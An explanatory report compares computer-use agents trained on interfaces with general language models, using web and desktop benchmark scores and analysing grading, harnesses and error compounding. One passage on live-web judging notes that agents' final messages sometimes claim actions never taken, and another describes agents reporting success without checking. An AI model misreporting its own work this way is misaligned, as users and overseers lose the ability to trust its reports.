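# Computer-use agents and general language models: what the performance gap on web and desktop tasks shows

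## How a computer-use agent works, and what sets a GUI-trained model apart

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating software, usually by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. It works through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use, so in principle it can handle any program that a person can. Some developers train a model mainly to operate interfaces, while others take a general model, also used for conversation, programming and other tasks, and give it control of a mouse and keyboard. Comparing the two approaches can help show whether a general model needs to train on recordings of software in use, or practice using software itself, before it can do this work well.

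### One task, click by click

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery address in an online shop. Amazon's *Add, Delete, and Manage Addresses* tells customers to open Your Addresses in Your Account, select Edit below the address, change the details, and select Update address. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the loop an agent follows for such a task. The model receives the request and outputs an action. A program around the model carries out the action on a real or virtual machine and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model replies without an action or reaches a limit on the number of turns (ten in Anthropic's sample code).

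On the address task, the loop might start with the model requesting a screenshot, which shows the shop's home page. The model writes that the account menu is at the top right and requests a left click at a pair of coordinates, say 1180 pixels from the left edge and 42 from the top. The surrounding program clicks there and returns a new screenshot, which shows the account page. The model then clicks Your Addresses and sees two saved addresses, each with an Edit link beneath it. It can pick the wrong address, or it can make a different kind of mistake by picking the right one and clicking a few pixels off. If the street names are too small to read, Claude can zoom in to get one region of the screen at full resolution. On the edit form, the model triple-clicks the street field to select the old text, types the new street, and then updates the town and postcode. It clicks Update address, takes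 a last screenshot to check whether the shop accepted the change, and tells the user that the job is done.

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a computer-use model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes the same loop formally. At step t the computer is in a state s_t, most of which the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a database or an unopened file. The agent sees only the screen image o_t. From that image and the history h_t (the instruction plus earlier images, thoughts and actions), it generates a written thought z_t and then an action a_t, with probability π(z_t, a_t | h_t, o_t). The action moves the computer to a new state, and the screen shows a new image. To save space, the model keeps only the five most recent screenshots and a compressed text record of everything before them, so on a long task the agent may no longer have the screenshot from the step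 where it made a mistake.

### What the agent sees and what it can do

An agent can receive a web page as a screenshot, as HTML code or as an accessibility tree, depending on its harness, the software around the model that supplies its observations, tools, memory and limits. The accessibility tree is the structured list of headings, links, fields and buttons that browsers and operating systems maintain for screen readers. It lists the last button of the address task with a role (button), a name (Update address) and an identifier, which the agent can use to act on the button without working out where it is on the screen. In the 2026 version of their study, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) gave online shopping tasks to GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus and found that the accessibility tree was the most important input for navigating a site. But Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *MMBench-GUI*,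 a benchmark that spans six platforms, that trees and HTML differ between platforms, contain a lot of noise and can become too long. Their own tests use only screenshots.

Actions vary as much as observations. Anthropic's toolset has 17 tools, most of them for mouse and keyboard input. Click coordinates refer to pixels in the screenshot, so a harness that shrinks the image before sending it must scale the model's coordinates back up, or the clicks will miss. Keystrokes don't need coordinates, and Anthropic suggests keyboard shortcuts where the model has trouble with dropdown menus and scrollbars. Many harnesses also offer a command-line interface (CLI), where the agent types commands to the operating system instead of using the screen. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus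 4.7 used about 37% on such work and about 37% on the GUI. An agent can therefore score well on a computer-use benchmark while making little use of the GUI.

An agent may also batch its actions. The model requests the triple-click, the typing and a screenshot in a single turn, and the harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Batching saves turns, but it makes "step" ambiguous, because one turn can now contain several actions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls in 103 turns per OSWorld 2.0 task with batching, and about 190 of each with one action per turn. The same step budget, the largest number of turns an agent may take on a task, therefore allows very different numbers of actions in different harnesses.

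The two mistakes on the address page correspond to two skills. Grounding is turning a description such as "the Edit link under the second address" into the right position on the screen. Planning is working out what to do next, in what order, and when to change course. Grounding was often the weak point of 2025 models. On MMBench-GUI, Wang and colleagues raised the success rate 2.8-fold by improving the grounding model while keeping the planner fixed, but only 1.15-fold by using a stronger planner with grounding roughly constant. In a later study, *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 619 failed runs of six agents to the step where each went wrong. Planning and perception accounted for 57.3% of these root causes, errors about when to stop for 23.5%, and execution errors such as a misplaced click for 19.1%. The difference between the two studies' results is only weak evidence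 that what holds agents back has changed, because the studies used different tasks and long workflows leave more room for bad plans.

A program usually checks whether the agent succeeded. For the address task, it would read the shop's database after the run and compare the stored address with the expected one, regardless of the steps the agent took. Each of the 369 desktop tasks in *OSWorld*, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, comes with such a script. One task in MMBench-GUI is to set an image's brightness to 40 in the editor GIMP within 50 steps, and a function checks the value.

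Such checks can miss errors that the people who wrote them did not foresee. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a script that checks only the waypoints would give credit for a driving route. Long tasks also need a finer measure than pass or fail. OSWorld 2.0 has an average of 27 checkpoints per task and reports both binary completion, the share of tasks that an agent finishes in full, and a partial score, the average share of checkpoints that it passes.

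### How errors compound

The address task takes perhaps a dozen actions, and a single bad one can spoil it. If each of N necessary steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing the task is p^N. An agent then finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time at 95% reliability per step, and about 82% of the time at 99%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even at 99%, the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Tasks have become much longer than that. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0. Over 318 steps, 99% reliability gives a success rate of about 4%, and finishing half of such tasks would require about 99.8% reliability per step.

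In that setting, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks. The formula would put its reliability at about 99.4% per step, but that estimate is unreliable. The 318 calls include screenshots, pauses and detours, so fewer than 318 steps had to go right (Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty). Also, 318 is an average over tasks of very unequal length, and most of the successes came from the shorter ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

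The steps are not independent either. One mistake tends to make the next more likely, because the agent builds on it. Wang and colleagues cite repeated runs of the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon, in which a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray from the usual path if the previous call had strayed.

Recovering from errors, by contrast, can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose an agent undoes a share r of its errors before they do harm, without taking extra steps. The chance of a lasting error at each step then falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). At 99% reliability per step over 318 steps, undoing half of the errors raises the success rate from 4% to about 20%, and undoing nine in ten raises it to about 73%.

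Wang and colleagues get a similar result from a slightly richer model, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. They assume a 3% chance per step that a clean run picks up an error and a 5% chance per step that a contaminated run fails permanently. After 100 steps, about a tenth of runs have not failed if the agent never repairs errors, compared with about six tenths if it has a 25% chance per step of repairing one. The parameters are illustrative, but over a wide range of them, a modest ability to repair errors helps more on long tasks than a small gain in accuracy.

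Current agents seem to be poor at recovering from their own errors. Hu and colleagues took failed runs, cut them at points from 0 to 25 steps after the error that caused the failure, and had each agent resume its own run with the history but no warning that anything was wrong. Two of the six agents, EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B, are trained for computer use; the others were the general models Kimi-K3, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. With three tries and up to 100 further steps per try, no agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks at any cutting point, and none recognised the inherited error in more than 44.0% of cases. Recognition alone helped surprisingly little, as runs in which the agent recognised the error succeeded 15.6% of the time, against 12.2% for the rest.

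These figures probably understate how often agents recover in ordinary work, since every test case comes from a run in which the agent failed to recover. They are also a poor guide to which agent recovers best, because the errors a strong agent fails to recover from may be harder to notice. Kimi-K3 recognised at most 18.5% of its own errors and OpenCUA-72B up to 26.1%, although Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of another set of tasks from a fresh start and OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1%.

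Part of the difficulty is that errors stay hidden. In the runs that Hu and colleagues annotated, the median delay between a mistake and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps, and in 60% of cases the sign came only at the final step. In the address task, for example, Amazon's page concerns addresses for *future* orders. An agent that should have redirected a parcel already on its way could edit the saved address, see that Amazon had accepted the change, and report success.

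Agents also do little to check and correct their work. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and recommends a prompt that makes it examine a screenshot after every step. On OSWorld 2.0, every model tested used less than 7% of its budget on recovery and repair. Partial recovery may not help much either. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of language-model agents in general, found that complete recovery from errors was associated with a higher task completion rate, while partial recovery did about as well as none.

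This matters for the question about training because a model could plausibly learn from practice how to repair mistakes. According to Hu and colleagues, most existing collections of interface recordings contain only flawless runs, so a model that imitates them never sees a mistake corrected. Practice in live software produces many mistakes. But a good general reasoner might need neither recordings nor practice, and instead work out from the screen that something has gone wrong.

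### Three labels

The OSWorld leaderboard has three categories of entries. *OSWorld* defines a general model as one with "broad, general-purpose capabilities"; it can be prompted to use a computer, but it can also hold a conversation or write code. A specialized model is one "trained specifically to serve as a computer-use agent", whose developers do not emphasise other abilities. The term "GUI-trained model" below means much the same but emphasises the training. An agentic framework combines one or more models of either kind in a "structured workflow", often with a GPT model to plan and a separate model to find the click targets.

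The framework category should be kept separate from the other two because a workflow can more than double a model's score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, includes July 2025 entries for OpenAI's o3 at 23.0% on its own and 51.0% when paired with the small grounding model Jedi-7B, both with 100 steps allowed.

The line between general and specialized models is not firm. The two labels describe what a model is for, and the definition of a general model does not mention training data. Xue and colleagues call EvoCUA a "native computer use agent". They trained it on tens of thousands of synthetic tasks, each with its own checking program, and on attempts at those tasks in large numbers of simulated desktops. Its actions are mouse events, keyboard input and a few control signals. Yet the leaderboard lists it as a general model, possibly because its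 developers describe it that way. The repository page, Meituan's *EvoCUA* (2026), calls it "A General-Purpose Multimodal Model Excelling at Computer Use", and its base, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, is a general model. The leaderboard also splits ByteDance's UI-TARS series, listing UI-TARS-250705 as general and UI-TARS-2-2509 as specialized, though both entries link to the same paper.

The gap between general and specialized models depends on how EvoCUA is classified. In the mid-January 2026 results for models with a budget of 50 steps and no extra accessibility-tree or coding channel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the models labeled general with 58.1%. EvoCUA, also labeled general, scored 56.7%, and the best model labeled specialized, OpenCUA-72B, scored 44.9%. Under these labels, general models led by 13 points. Classifying EvoCUA as specialized, based on its training, reduces the lead to 1.4 points,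 which is close to nothing with one run per model.

Under OSWorld's definition, a model is general if it can also do tasks other than computer use, however much its developer may have trained it on interface recordings or practice in simulated software. A general model's good score therefore doesn't show that interaction data were unnecessary.

### Three explanations of a gap

One kind of model can outscore the other for at least three reasons, and each has different consequences for building a better agent.

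One possible explanation for the gap is that general models lack interaction data. A model can learn what an address form looks like from pictures and text on the web, but it learns less from them about what happens after a click. For example, a list of suggested addresses may drop down over the next field and intercept the next click. If a general model trails for this reason, then training it on more trajectories (records of the screens, reasoning and actions in whole attempts at a task) should close the gap with the harness unchanged, and do so more effectively than an equal amount of other training.

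A model may also lack general ability, so that it drops a condition the user stated, misreads a receipt, or guesses when it should have asked. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most of the failures it analysed to such lapses rather than to basic GUI control or coding. If this explanation is right, scores should follow the strength of the underlying model, and interface training alone should add little on long tasks. The explanation applies to GUI-trained models at least as much as to general ones, since many GUI-trained models are small.

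Score gaps may reflect differences between the tests more than differences between the models. Step budgets, forms of observation, permitted actions and grading rules all affect scores. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, gives its agent shell commands on OSWorld 2.0, where the main official baselines typically rely on GUI actions alone, so a higher score for that agent would not by itself show that its model is better. Running the same model under both conditions would measure the effect of such a difference.

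Published comparisons usually don't separate the effects of general ability, available actions and GUI training. On MyPCBench, a set of 184 tasks on a simulated user's desktop, Hu and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks in at least one of three tries, against 18.1% for EvoCUA-32B. But GPT 5.5 is the stronger model in general, and EvoCUA had only GUI actions, while the general models had a command line where their harnesses supported one. It is also unclear from the result how much GUI training GPT 5.5 received. EvoCUA did better than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model of similar total size, which scored 9.2%. Yet OpenCUA-72B, which is also GUI-trained and larger than either, scored only 5.1%. Whether the experiment favours general or GUI-trained models therefore depends on which pair is compared.

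## Scores on web tasks

In mid-2026, the best GUI-trained models and the best general models scored within a few points of each other on WebArena, the oldest of the three main web benchmarks. Which kind scored higher depended on who ran the test.

### WebArena in mid-2026

WebArena dates from 2023 and has 812 tasks set on working copies of websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. Testers run the copies on their own servers and can reset them before each run, so every agent starts with the same pages. A script then compares the agent's answer with a reference answer or checks the state of the site.

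Alibaba's MAI-UI Team trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen-UI-Agent, to operate phones, browsers and desktops. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives its WebArena score as 73.6%. The team also ran the leading general models in the same setup. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 71.9%, 1.7 points lower, followed by GPT-5.5 at 69.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.3%. Another Alibaba group, the Qwen Team, found the general models ahead. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), written with XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, reports 64.2% for the team's own GUI-trained model, Qwen-CUA, compared with 65.6% for Opus 4.8 and 68.9% for GPT-5.5, a lead of 4.7 points for GPT-5.5.

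That reversal need not be a contradiction, since Qwen-UI-Agent may simply be better at websites than Qwen-CUA. But the scores of the general models ought to match, and they don't. Opus 4.8 differs by 6.3 points between the reports, almost four times its distance from Qwen-UI-Agent. GPT-5.5 differs by only 0.6, so Opus beats GPT-5.5 in one report and loses to it in the other. The largest discrepancy concerns Alibaba's own general model, Qwen3.7, at 59.0% in the MAI-UI Team's test and 46.2% in the Qwen Team's table. (Both reports give it 73.3% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified, so they probably mean the same version.)

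Chance explains little of this. On 812 tasks, a score near 70% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 1.6 points, or 13 tasks. Qwen-UI-Agent leads Opus by about 14 tasks, a gap that could vanish in a repeat run. Opus's own score shifted by about 51 tasks, and Qwen3.7's by about 104.

Grading may account for part of it. The MAI-UI Team found wrong reference answers and faulty scoring scripts when it first ran WebArena, and corrected them by hand before producing its results. The developers of Kimi K2.5 had also used a corrected version. Scripts for web tasks tend to reject valid work more often than they accept bad work, so corrections should raise scores. But they would have to raise scores very unevenly to add 6 points to Opus and almost nothing to GPT-5.5. Private corrections can also favor a developer's own model, because a developer that doesn't check every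 task with equal care is more likely to find errors that lower its own model's score than errors that lower a rival's. WebArena-Verified, a shared corrected version, avoids this problem, but both Alibaba reports use WebArena itself. The news site AIgazine reports 67.3% on WebArena-Verified for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2.

The test setups also differ. The Qwen Team describes a test in which agents see only screenshots and use only a mouse and keyboard, but Qwen-UI-Agent's full action set includes shell commands and batches of actions. Reasoning effort may matter even more. When the Qwen Team ran other models itself, it used high-effort settings for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but turned off Qwen3.7's thinking mode, which could explain much of that model's low score. However, the team took most of its other comparison scores from official reports, and its appendix does not give the source of each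 WebArena score.

Comparing scores across reports can therefore make either kind of model look better. Qwen-UI-Agent's 73.6% is 8.0 points above the lower score for Opus, and Qwen-CUA's 64.2% is 7.7 points below the higher one. Within its own report, each GUI-trained model is less than two points from Opus, with Qwen-UI-Agent above it and Qwen-CUA below. These smaller gaps suggest that neither kind of model had a demonstrable lead at the top of WebArena.

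Even wide gaps are less reliable than they look. Qwen-CUA's own report places it 18 points above Qwen3.7, but the lead would be only 5 points using the MAI-UI Team's score for Qwen3.7. The harness, or the framework around the model, can matter more than either the model or the grading. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena (refactored)* lists scores for GPT-5 from 26.4% to 86.3% on a refactored WebArena, depending on the harness.

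Qwen-UI-Agent scores 4.6 points below the usual human baseline for WebArena, which is 78.2%. But people earned that baseline on the original tasks, where wrong reference answers lowered their scores too, so the true gap is probably larger.

### Live websites and their judges

Developers can train on sites much like WebArena's. The Qwen Team, for example, built mock versions of widely used web services to train Qwen-CUA. Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager use the live web, which is harder to train for but changes between tests.

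*An Illusion of Progress* (2025), from the OSU NLP group at Ohio State University, introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. The group sorts the tasks by the number of steps a human annotator needed: up to five for easy, six to ten for medium, and eleven or more for hard. Each run must start from the site named in the task, because an agent that starts from a search engine may find an easier site.

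No script can check a live shop's database, so people or language models have to judge the runs. OSU NLP keeps one leaderboard for human verdicts and another for WebJudge, an automatic judge that should run on OpenAI's o4-mini. WebJudge agrees with human judges on 85.7% of runs. Many of the disagreements cancel out, so the two methods' overall success rates differ by only 3.8 points. The group tells developers to leave the agent's final message out of the record they submit, since these messages sometimes describe actions the agent never took and WebJudge tends to accept them as real. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers paid human review, with several reviewers per task followed by a quality check.

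WebVoyager is older and smaller, with 643 tasks on 15 live sites, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks AI products. People judged the runs, and WebVoyager also introduced an automatic judge, GPT-4V, which evaluated runs using the agent's answer and screenshots.

The choice of judge makes a large difference to scores on both benchmarks. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* lists 42.3% as the best result on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, achieved by GPT-5 in a simple agent program called SeeAct. AIgazine reports 92.8% on the same 300 tasks for GPT-5.4, working from screenshots. The newer model and different harness must account for some of the 50-point gap, but Steel.dev warns that scores can also depend heavily on whether people, WebJudge or a developer's own judge did the grading. Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* says the project has stopped adding new models in order to work on measuring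 reliability, so its leaderboard can't be used to check the newer scores.

The available score for Opus 4.8 is 84%. An employee of Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, reported it, and Vellum, which sells AI development tools, repeated it. The highest human-judged score in August 2026 was 97.7%, by a system called Hark. Hark failed seven of the 300 tasks, which leaves too little room for the benchmark to distinguish the strongest agents. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* does not class Hark as a general model, a GUI-trained model or a framework, so its score can't be used as evidence for either general models or specialized agents.

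Wizwand's *Web Navigation on WebVoyager (test)*, last updated in February 2026, lists WebVoyager scores for both GUI-trained and general models. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, a GUI-trained model, leads with 87%. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5, also GUI-trained, has 84.8%, and the general model Claude 3.7 has 84.1%. The list does not include the agentic framework Surfer 2, which scored 97.1% according to gentic.news.

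| Benchmark | System | Kind | Score | Date | Setup and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Qwen-UI-Agent (27B) | GUI-trained | 73.6% | mid-2026 | Corrected grading; *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| WebArena | Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 71.9% | mid-2026 | Same setup and source |
| WebArena | GPT-5.5 | General | 69.5% | mid-2026 | Same setup and source |
| WebArena | GPT-5.5 | General | 68.9% | mid-2026 | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard, as described in *Qwen-CUA* |
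| WebArena | Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 65.6% | mid-2026 | Same setup and source |
| WebArena | Qwen-CUA | GUI-trained | 64.2% | mid-2026 | Same setup and source |
| WebArena-Verified | GPT-5.4 | General | 67.3% | early 2026 | Page code and screenshots; AIgazine |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hark | Not stated | 97.7% | August 2026 | Human judges; Yutori |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4 | General | 92.8% | early 2026 | Screenshots; AIgazine |
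| Online-Mind2Web | Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 84% | mid-2026 | Customer's figure; Vellum |
| Online-Mind2Web | OpenAI Operator | GUI-trained | 61% | April 2025 | Human judges; *An Illusion of Progress* |
| WebVoyager | OpenAI Computer-Using Agent | GUI-trained | 87% | January 2025 | Developer's figure; Wizwand |
| WebVoyager | UI-TARS-1.5 | GUI-trained | 84.8% | listed February 2026 | Wizwand |
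| WebVoyager | Claude 3.7 | General | 84.1% | listed February 2026 | Wizwand |

### How the gap moved

In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent in the original WebArena study finished about 14% of the tasks. Training models to operate a screen then seemed to raise scores sharply. When OpenAI released its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025, it reported 58.1% on WebArena, according to gentic.news, and 87% on WebVoyager. Wizwand lists the general model GPT-4o at 55.5% on WebVoyager, more than 30 points lower.

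Even then, the scores did not cleanly separate computer-use agents from general models. Claude 3.7, a general model, came within three points of OpenAI's agent. Much of the apparent progress also depended on WebVoyager. In the Ohio State group's human evaluation, Operator, the product built on the Computer-Using Agent, completed 61% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Apart from Operator and Claude 3.7, many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, which dated from early 2024.

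By mid-2026 the 30-point gap had shrunk to a few points among the leading models on WebArena, but not among small open models. In Wizwand's list, the general model Qwen3-VL scores 35.2% with 2 billion parameters, 45.2% with 8 billion and 47.5% with 30 billion. GUI-trained models of the same sizes, from the UI-Venus-1.5 and Holo2 series, score 21 to 36 points higher. The smallest UI-Venus model, at 56.4%, scores slightly higher than GPT-4o. The figures may come from different setups, but such a large difference at every size is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap at the top seems to have closed because the strongest general models improved, while small general models still do poorly at operating websites.

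It is unclear whether the top scores are still level, because developers now publish fewer scores on these benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's September launch page, includes results for desktop tasks and for locating targets on the screen. It cites Mind2Web only for speed, reporting that tasks took a little over half as long as with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because OpenAI had also updated the harness. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, there is a web score from a third party, Browser Use, which makes an open-source program for running web agents. Its *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* (2026) reports that the model completed 80% of 100 live-web tasks, 12 points more than GPT-5.5, at a cost of about $5.80 per task. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are newer than every model in the table, so a new gap could have opened in either direction.

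### Professional work on uncooperative sites

Harder tasks may reveal differences that ordinary shopping and search tasks hide. *RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from e-commerce risk checks at the payments group Ant. An agent might have to confirm a merchant's registration, trace a parcel, or find out whether a payment page is genuine. The sites are live, and many hinder the agent with CAPTCHAs, pop-ups, redirects and slow pages.

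The benchmark has 1,513 tasks in eight areas. For 443 of them, experts wrote a step-by-step procedure for the agent to follow, and another 443 are the same tasks with the procedure removed. The remaining 627 never had one. Agents receive a screenshot and the page's structure, and may take at most 20 steps. Answers such as numbers are graded by exact match, and free text is graded by a language model.

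Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1%, GPT-5.2 48.7%, and the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B 47.1%. Of the five GUI-trained models, three (ShowUI-2B, GUI-G1-3B and UI-TARS-72B) finished no tasks, and a fourth, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, finished 1.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the scale of the underlying model matters far more than training on interfaces.

Chen and colleagues' own results give reasons to doubt that the zeros measure skill at using websites. All the models had to use the prompt and action format of the Browser Use program. In the failed runs that the team examined, ShowUI-2B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B often chose a sensible next goal but then picked the wrong type of action or filled in invalid values, and they repeated similar errors after being corrected. The harness ends a run after three failed actions in a row, so a model that cannot write actions in the expected form scores zero even if it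 could browse well with its own controls. The general models InternVL3.5-38B and GLM-4.6V also scored low, at 2.2% and 6.3%.

The fifth GUI-trained model supports this explanation. BU-30B is a version of Qwen3-VL-30B that its developers trained on data from Browser Use, so its training covered the format. It scored 32.4%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.2 points more than the original Qwen3-VL-30B. When Chen and colleagues replaced the detailed system prompt with a short, unfamiliar one, BU-30B fell to 15.9%, below the original model, which slipped only from 24.2% to 21.8%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that specialised training can damage a model's ability to generalise, though the evidence comes from one model and one change of prompt.

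They also let two small general models practise in the benchmark's environment by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the resulting rewards. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 20.2% to 36.4%. The abstract describes this as an improvement of 16.2%, but it is a gain of 16.2 percentage points, or 80% of the starting score. The trained model overtook both BU-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi-VL-A3B rose from 12.2% to 20.0%. Unlike BU-30B's advantage, the gains also appeared with the short prompt, where Qwen3-VL-8B went from 17.5% to 32.3% and Kimi-VL-A3B from 10.6% to 18.9%. (The paper prints the former gain as 13.8 points, but its scores imply 14.8.)

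Increasing model size also raised scores, from 24.2% at 30 billion parameters to 47.1% at 235 billion within the Qwen3-VL family, a gain of 22.9 points. Practice raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by about 70% as much. This is some evidence against the claim that scale matters far more than everything else, at least for small models in an environment they have practised in.

The strongest models failed for other reasons. Gemini 3 Pro completed 69.8% of the customs tasks, where the instructions name the website, but only 39.1% of the payment checks, where the agent has to explore several unfamiliar sites. Chen and colleagues found that leading models often stopped looking for another route when a page blocked them, and had trouble combining evidence from many pages. Practice at whole investigations might fix these problems, but more practice at clicking probably would not.

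### What a ranking can say about cause

In the MAI-UI Team's test, Qwen-UI-Agent beat Kimi K2.6, a general model with about a trillion parameters, by 17.8 points despite being less than a thirtieth of its size. A high WebArena score therefore does not require a very large model. GPT-5.4's score on Online-Mind2Web shows that a model can handle most everyday web tasks without being a specialist, but a general model's score does not show that it was trained without interaction data.

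The order of the scores is much weaker evidence for why one model beats another. The 1.7 points between Qwen-UI-Agent and Opus 4.8 are the net result of every difference between them, so the small gap does not show that GUI training has little effect. A great deal of interface training could easily raise a modest model to the level of a much stronger model that had less, which would be a large effect despite the small gap in scores.

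The choice of harness can also determine which models score higher. The MAI-UI Team tested general models in the setup it used for its own agent, and the general models scored lower. Chen and colleagues tested GUI-trained models in a format that most of them had not learned, and there the GUI-trained models scored lower. Letting every model use the controls its developer recommends would remove this handicap, but the models would then differ in their tools as well as their training.

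The practice runs on RiskWebWorld come closer to identifying a cause because they compare the same model before and after training, but they don't show what Qwen3-VL-8B learned. It may have become better at investigating merchants on difficult websites, or it may mainly have stopped making the invalid actions that end so many small models' runs. Training a second copy for just as long on tasks with the same action format but no websites would help distinguish these explanations.

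## Scores on desktop tasks

On OSWorld-Verified, the main benchmark of short desktop tasks, the lead changed between general and GUI-trained models four times within a year. General models were ahead in August 2026. They are also ahead on OSWorld 2.0, where most tasks would take a person more than an hour. The strongest argument for using GUI-trained models is now their lower price.

### OSWorld and its corrected release

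XLANG Lab released OSWorld in April 2024. Its 369 tasks run on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine and use ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP, Thunderbird and Chrome. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and an agent takes about 30 steps on average. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model at the time completed 12.24%. According to *OSWorld*, the models struggled mainly with grounding and with "operational knowledge", or knowing how a particular program works. A model could plausibly learn both from interaction data, so GUI training seemed likely to raise scores on OSWorld.

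XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a corrected release on 28 July 2025, which fixed faulty tasks that users had reported and added a cloud setup that cuts a full evaluation to under an hour. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some scores cover 361 tasks and others 369. XLANG Lab runs most submitted agents itself under uniform settings, although institutions it trusts can submit records of their own runs. The official results are therefore better evidence about the gap than the WebArena scores, for which each developer tested its rivals in its own way. The human baseline predates the repairs, so it may be a little too low for the corrected tasks.

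### How the lead changed hands

The table below shows the best result of each kind on selected dates, taken from Yutori's copy of the official results. It includes only runs without extra accessibility-tree or coding channels and uses the leaderboard's labels.

| Date of result | Best general model | Best GUI-trained model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 43.9% | OpenCUA-32B, 34.8% | General, 9.1 points |
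| 14 October 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 43.9% | UI-TARS-2, 53.1% | GUI-trained, 9.2 points |
| 31 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | DeepMiner-Mano-72B, 53.9% | General, 9.0 points |
| 8 March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% | DeepMiner-Mano-72B, 53.9% | General, 18.2 points |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 73.1% | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | GUI-trained, 7.3 points |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, 80.7% | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | General, 0.3 points |
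| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | General, 5.6 points |

The first results, from July 2025, favor either computer-use agents or general models, depending on which two are compared. OpenAI's computer-use-preview, the developer version of its Computer-Using Agent, scored 31.3%, while the company's general model o3 scored 23.0% at best. The gap was wider between two open models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model, scored 5.0%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a GUI-trained model with about a tenth as many parameters, scored 27.4%. But Claude 4 Sonnet, a general model, outscored every GUI-trained model on the leaderboard. It also beat o3 by 21 points, which the distinction between computer-use agents and general models can't explain, since both are general models.

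The gap between OpenAI's two models also depended on the step limit. Computer-use-preview led o3 by 16.9 points with 15 steps, 14.1 with 50, and 7.5 with 100. When the limit rose from 50 to 100 steps, o3 gained almost 6 points, while the GUI-trained computer-use-preview gained nothing. GUI training may therefore have made the agent quicker as well as more capable, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only one or two runs.

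GUI-trained models took the lead in October 2025 only because of the order of the tests. OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0% on 1 October, and ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 scored 53.1% two weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears on the leaderboard only on 31 October, although its version number is dated 29 September. If XLANG Lab had posted that score immediately, general models would have kept their lead. General models' lead grew to 18 points over the following winter, or to about 15 if EvoCUA counts as GUI-trained.

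In April 2026, Holo3-35B-A3B, from the French company H Company, scored 80.4%. It has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. Its score was 7.3 points higher than that of Kimi K2.6, a much larger general model whose result has the same date. These two were the first models on the official board to pass the human baseline with screen-only runs. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported scores above the baseline from their own tests: 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March.

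The board overstates Holo3's lead because it omits some of Holo3's strongest rivals. Its screen-only rows include no Gemini models and no OpenAI models newer than those of July 2025. XLANG Lab's own June 2026 paper on OSWorld 2.0 cites a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. That score is higher than Holo3's and appeared before Muse Spark 1.1 overtook Holo3 on the board. Holo3 probably led all publicly available models for some weeks at most.

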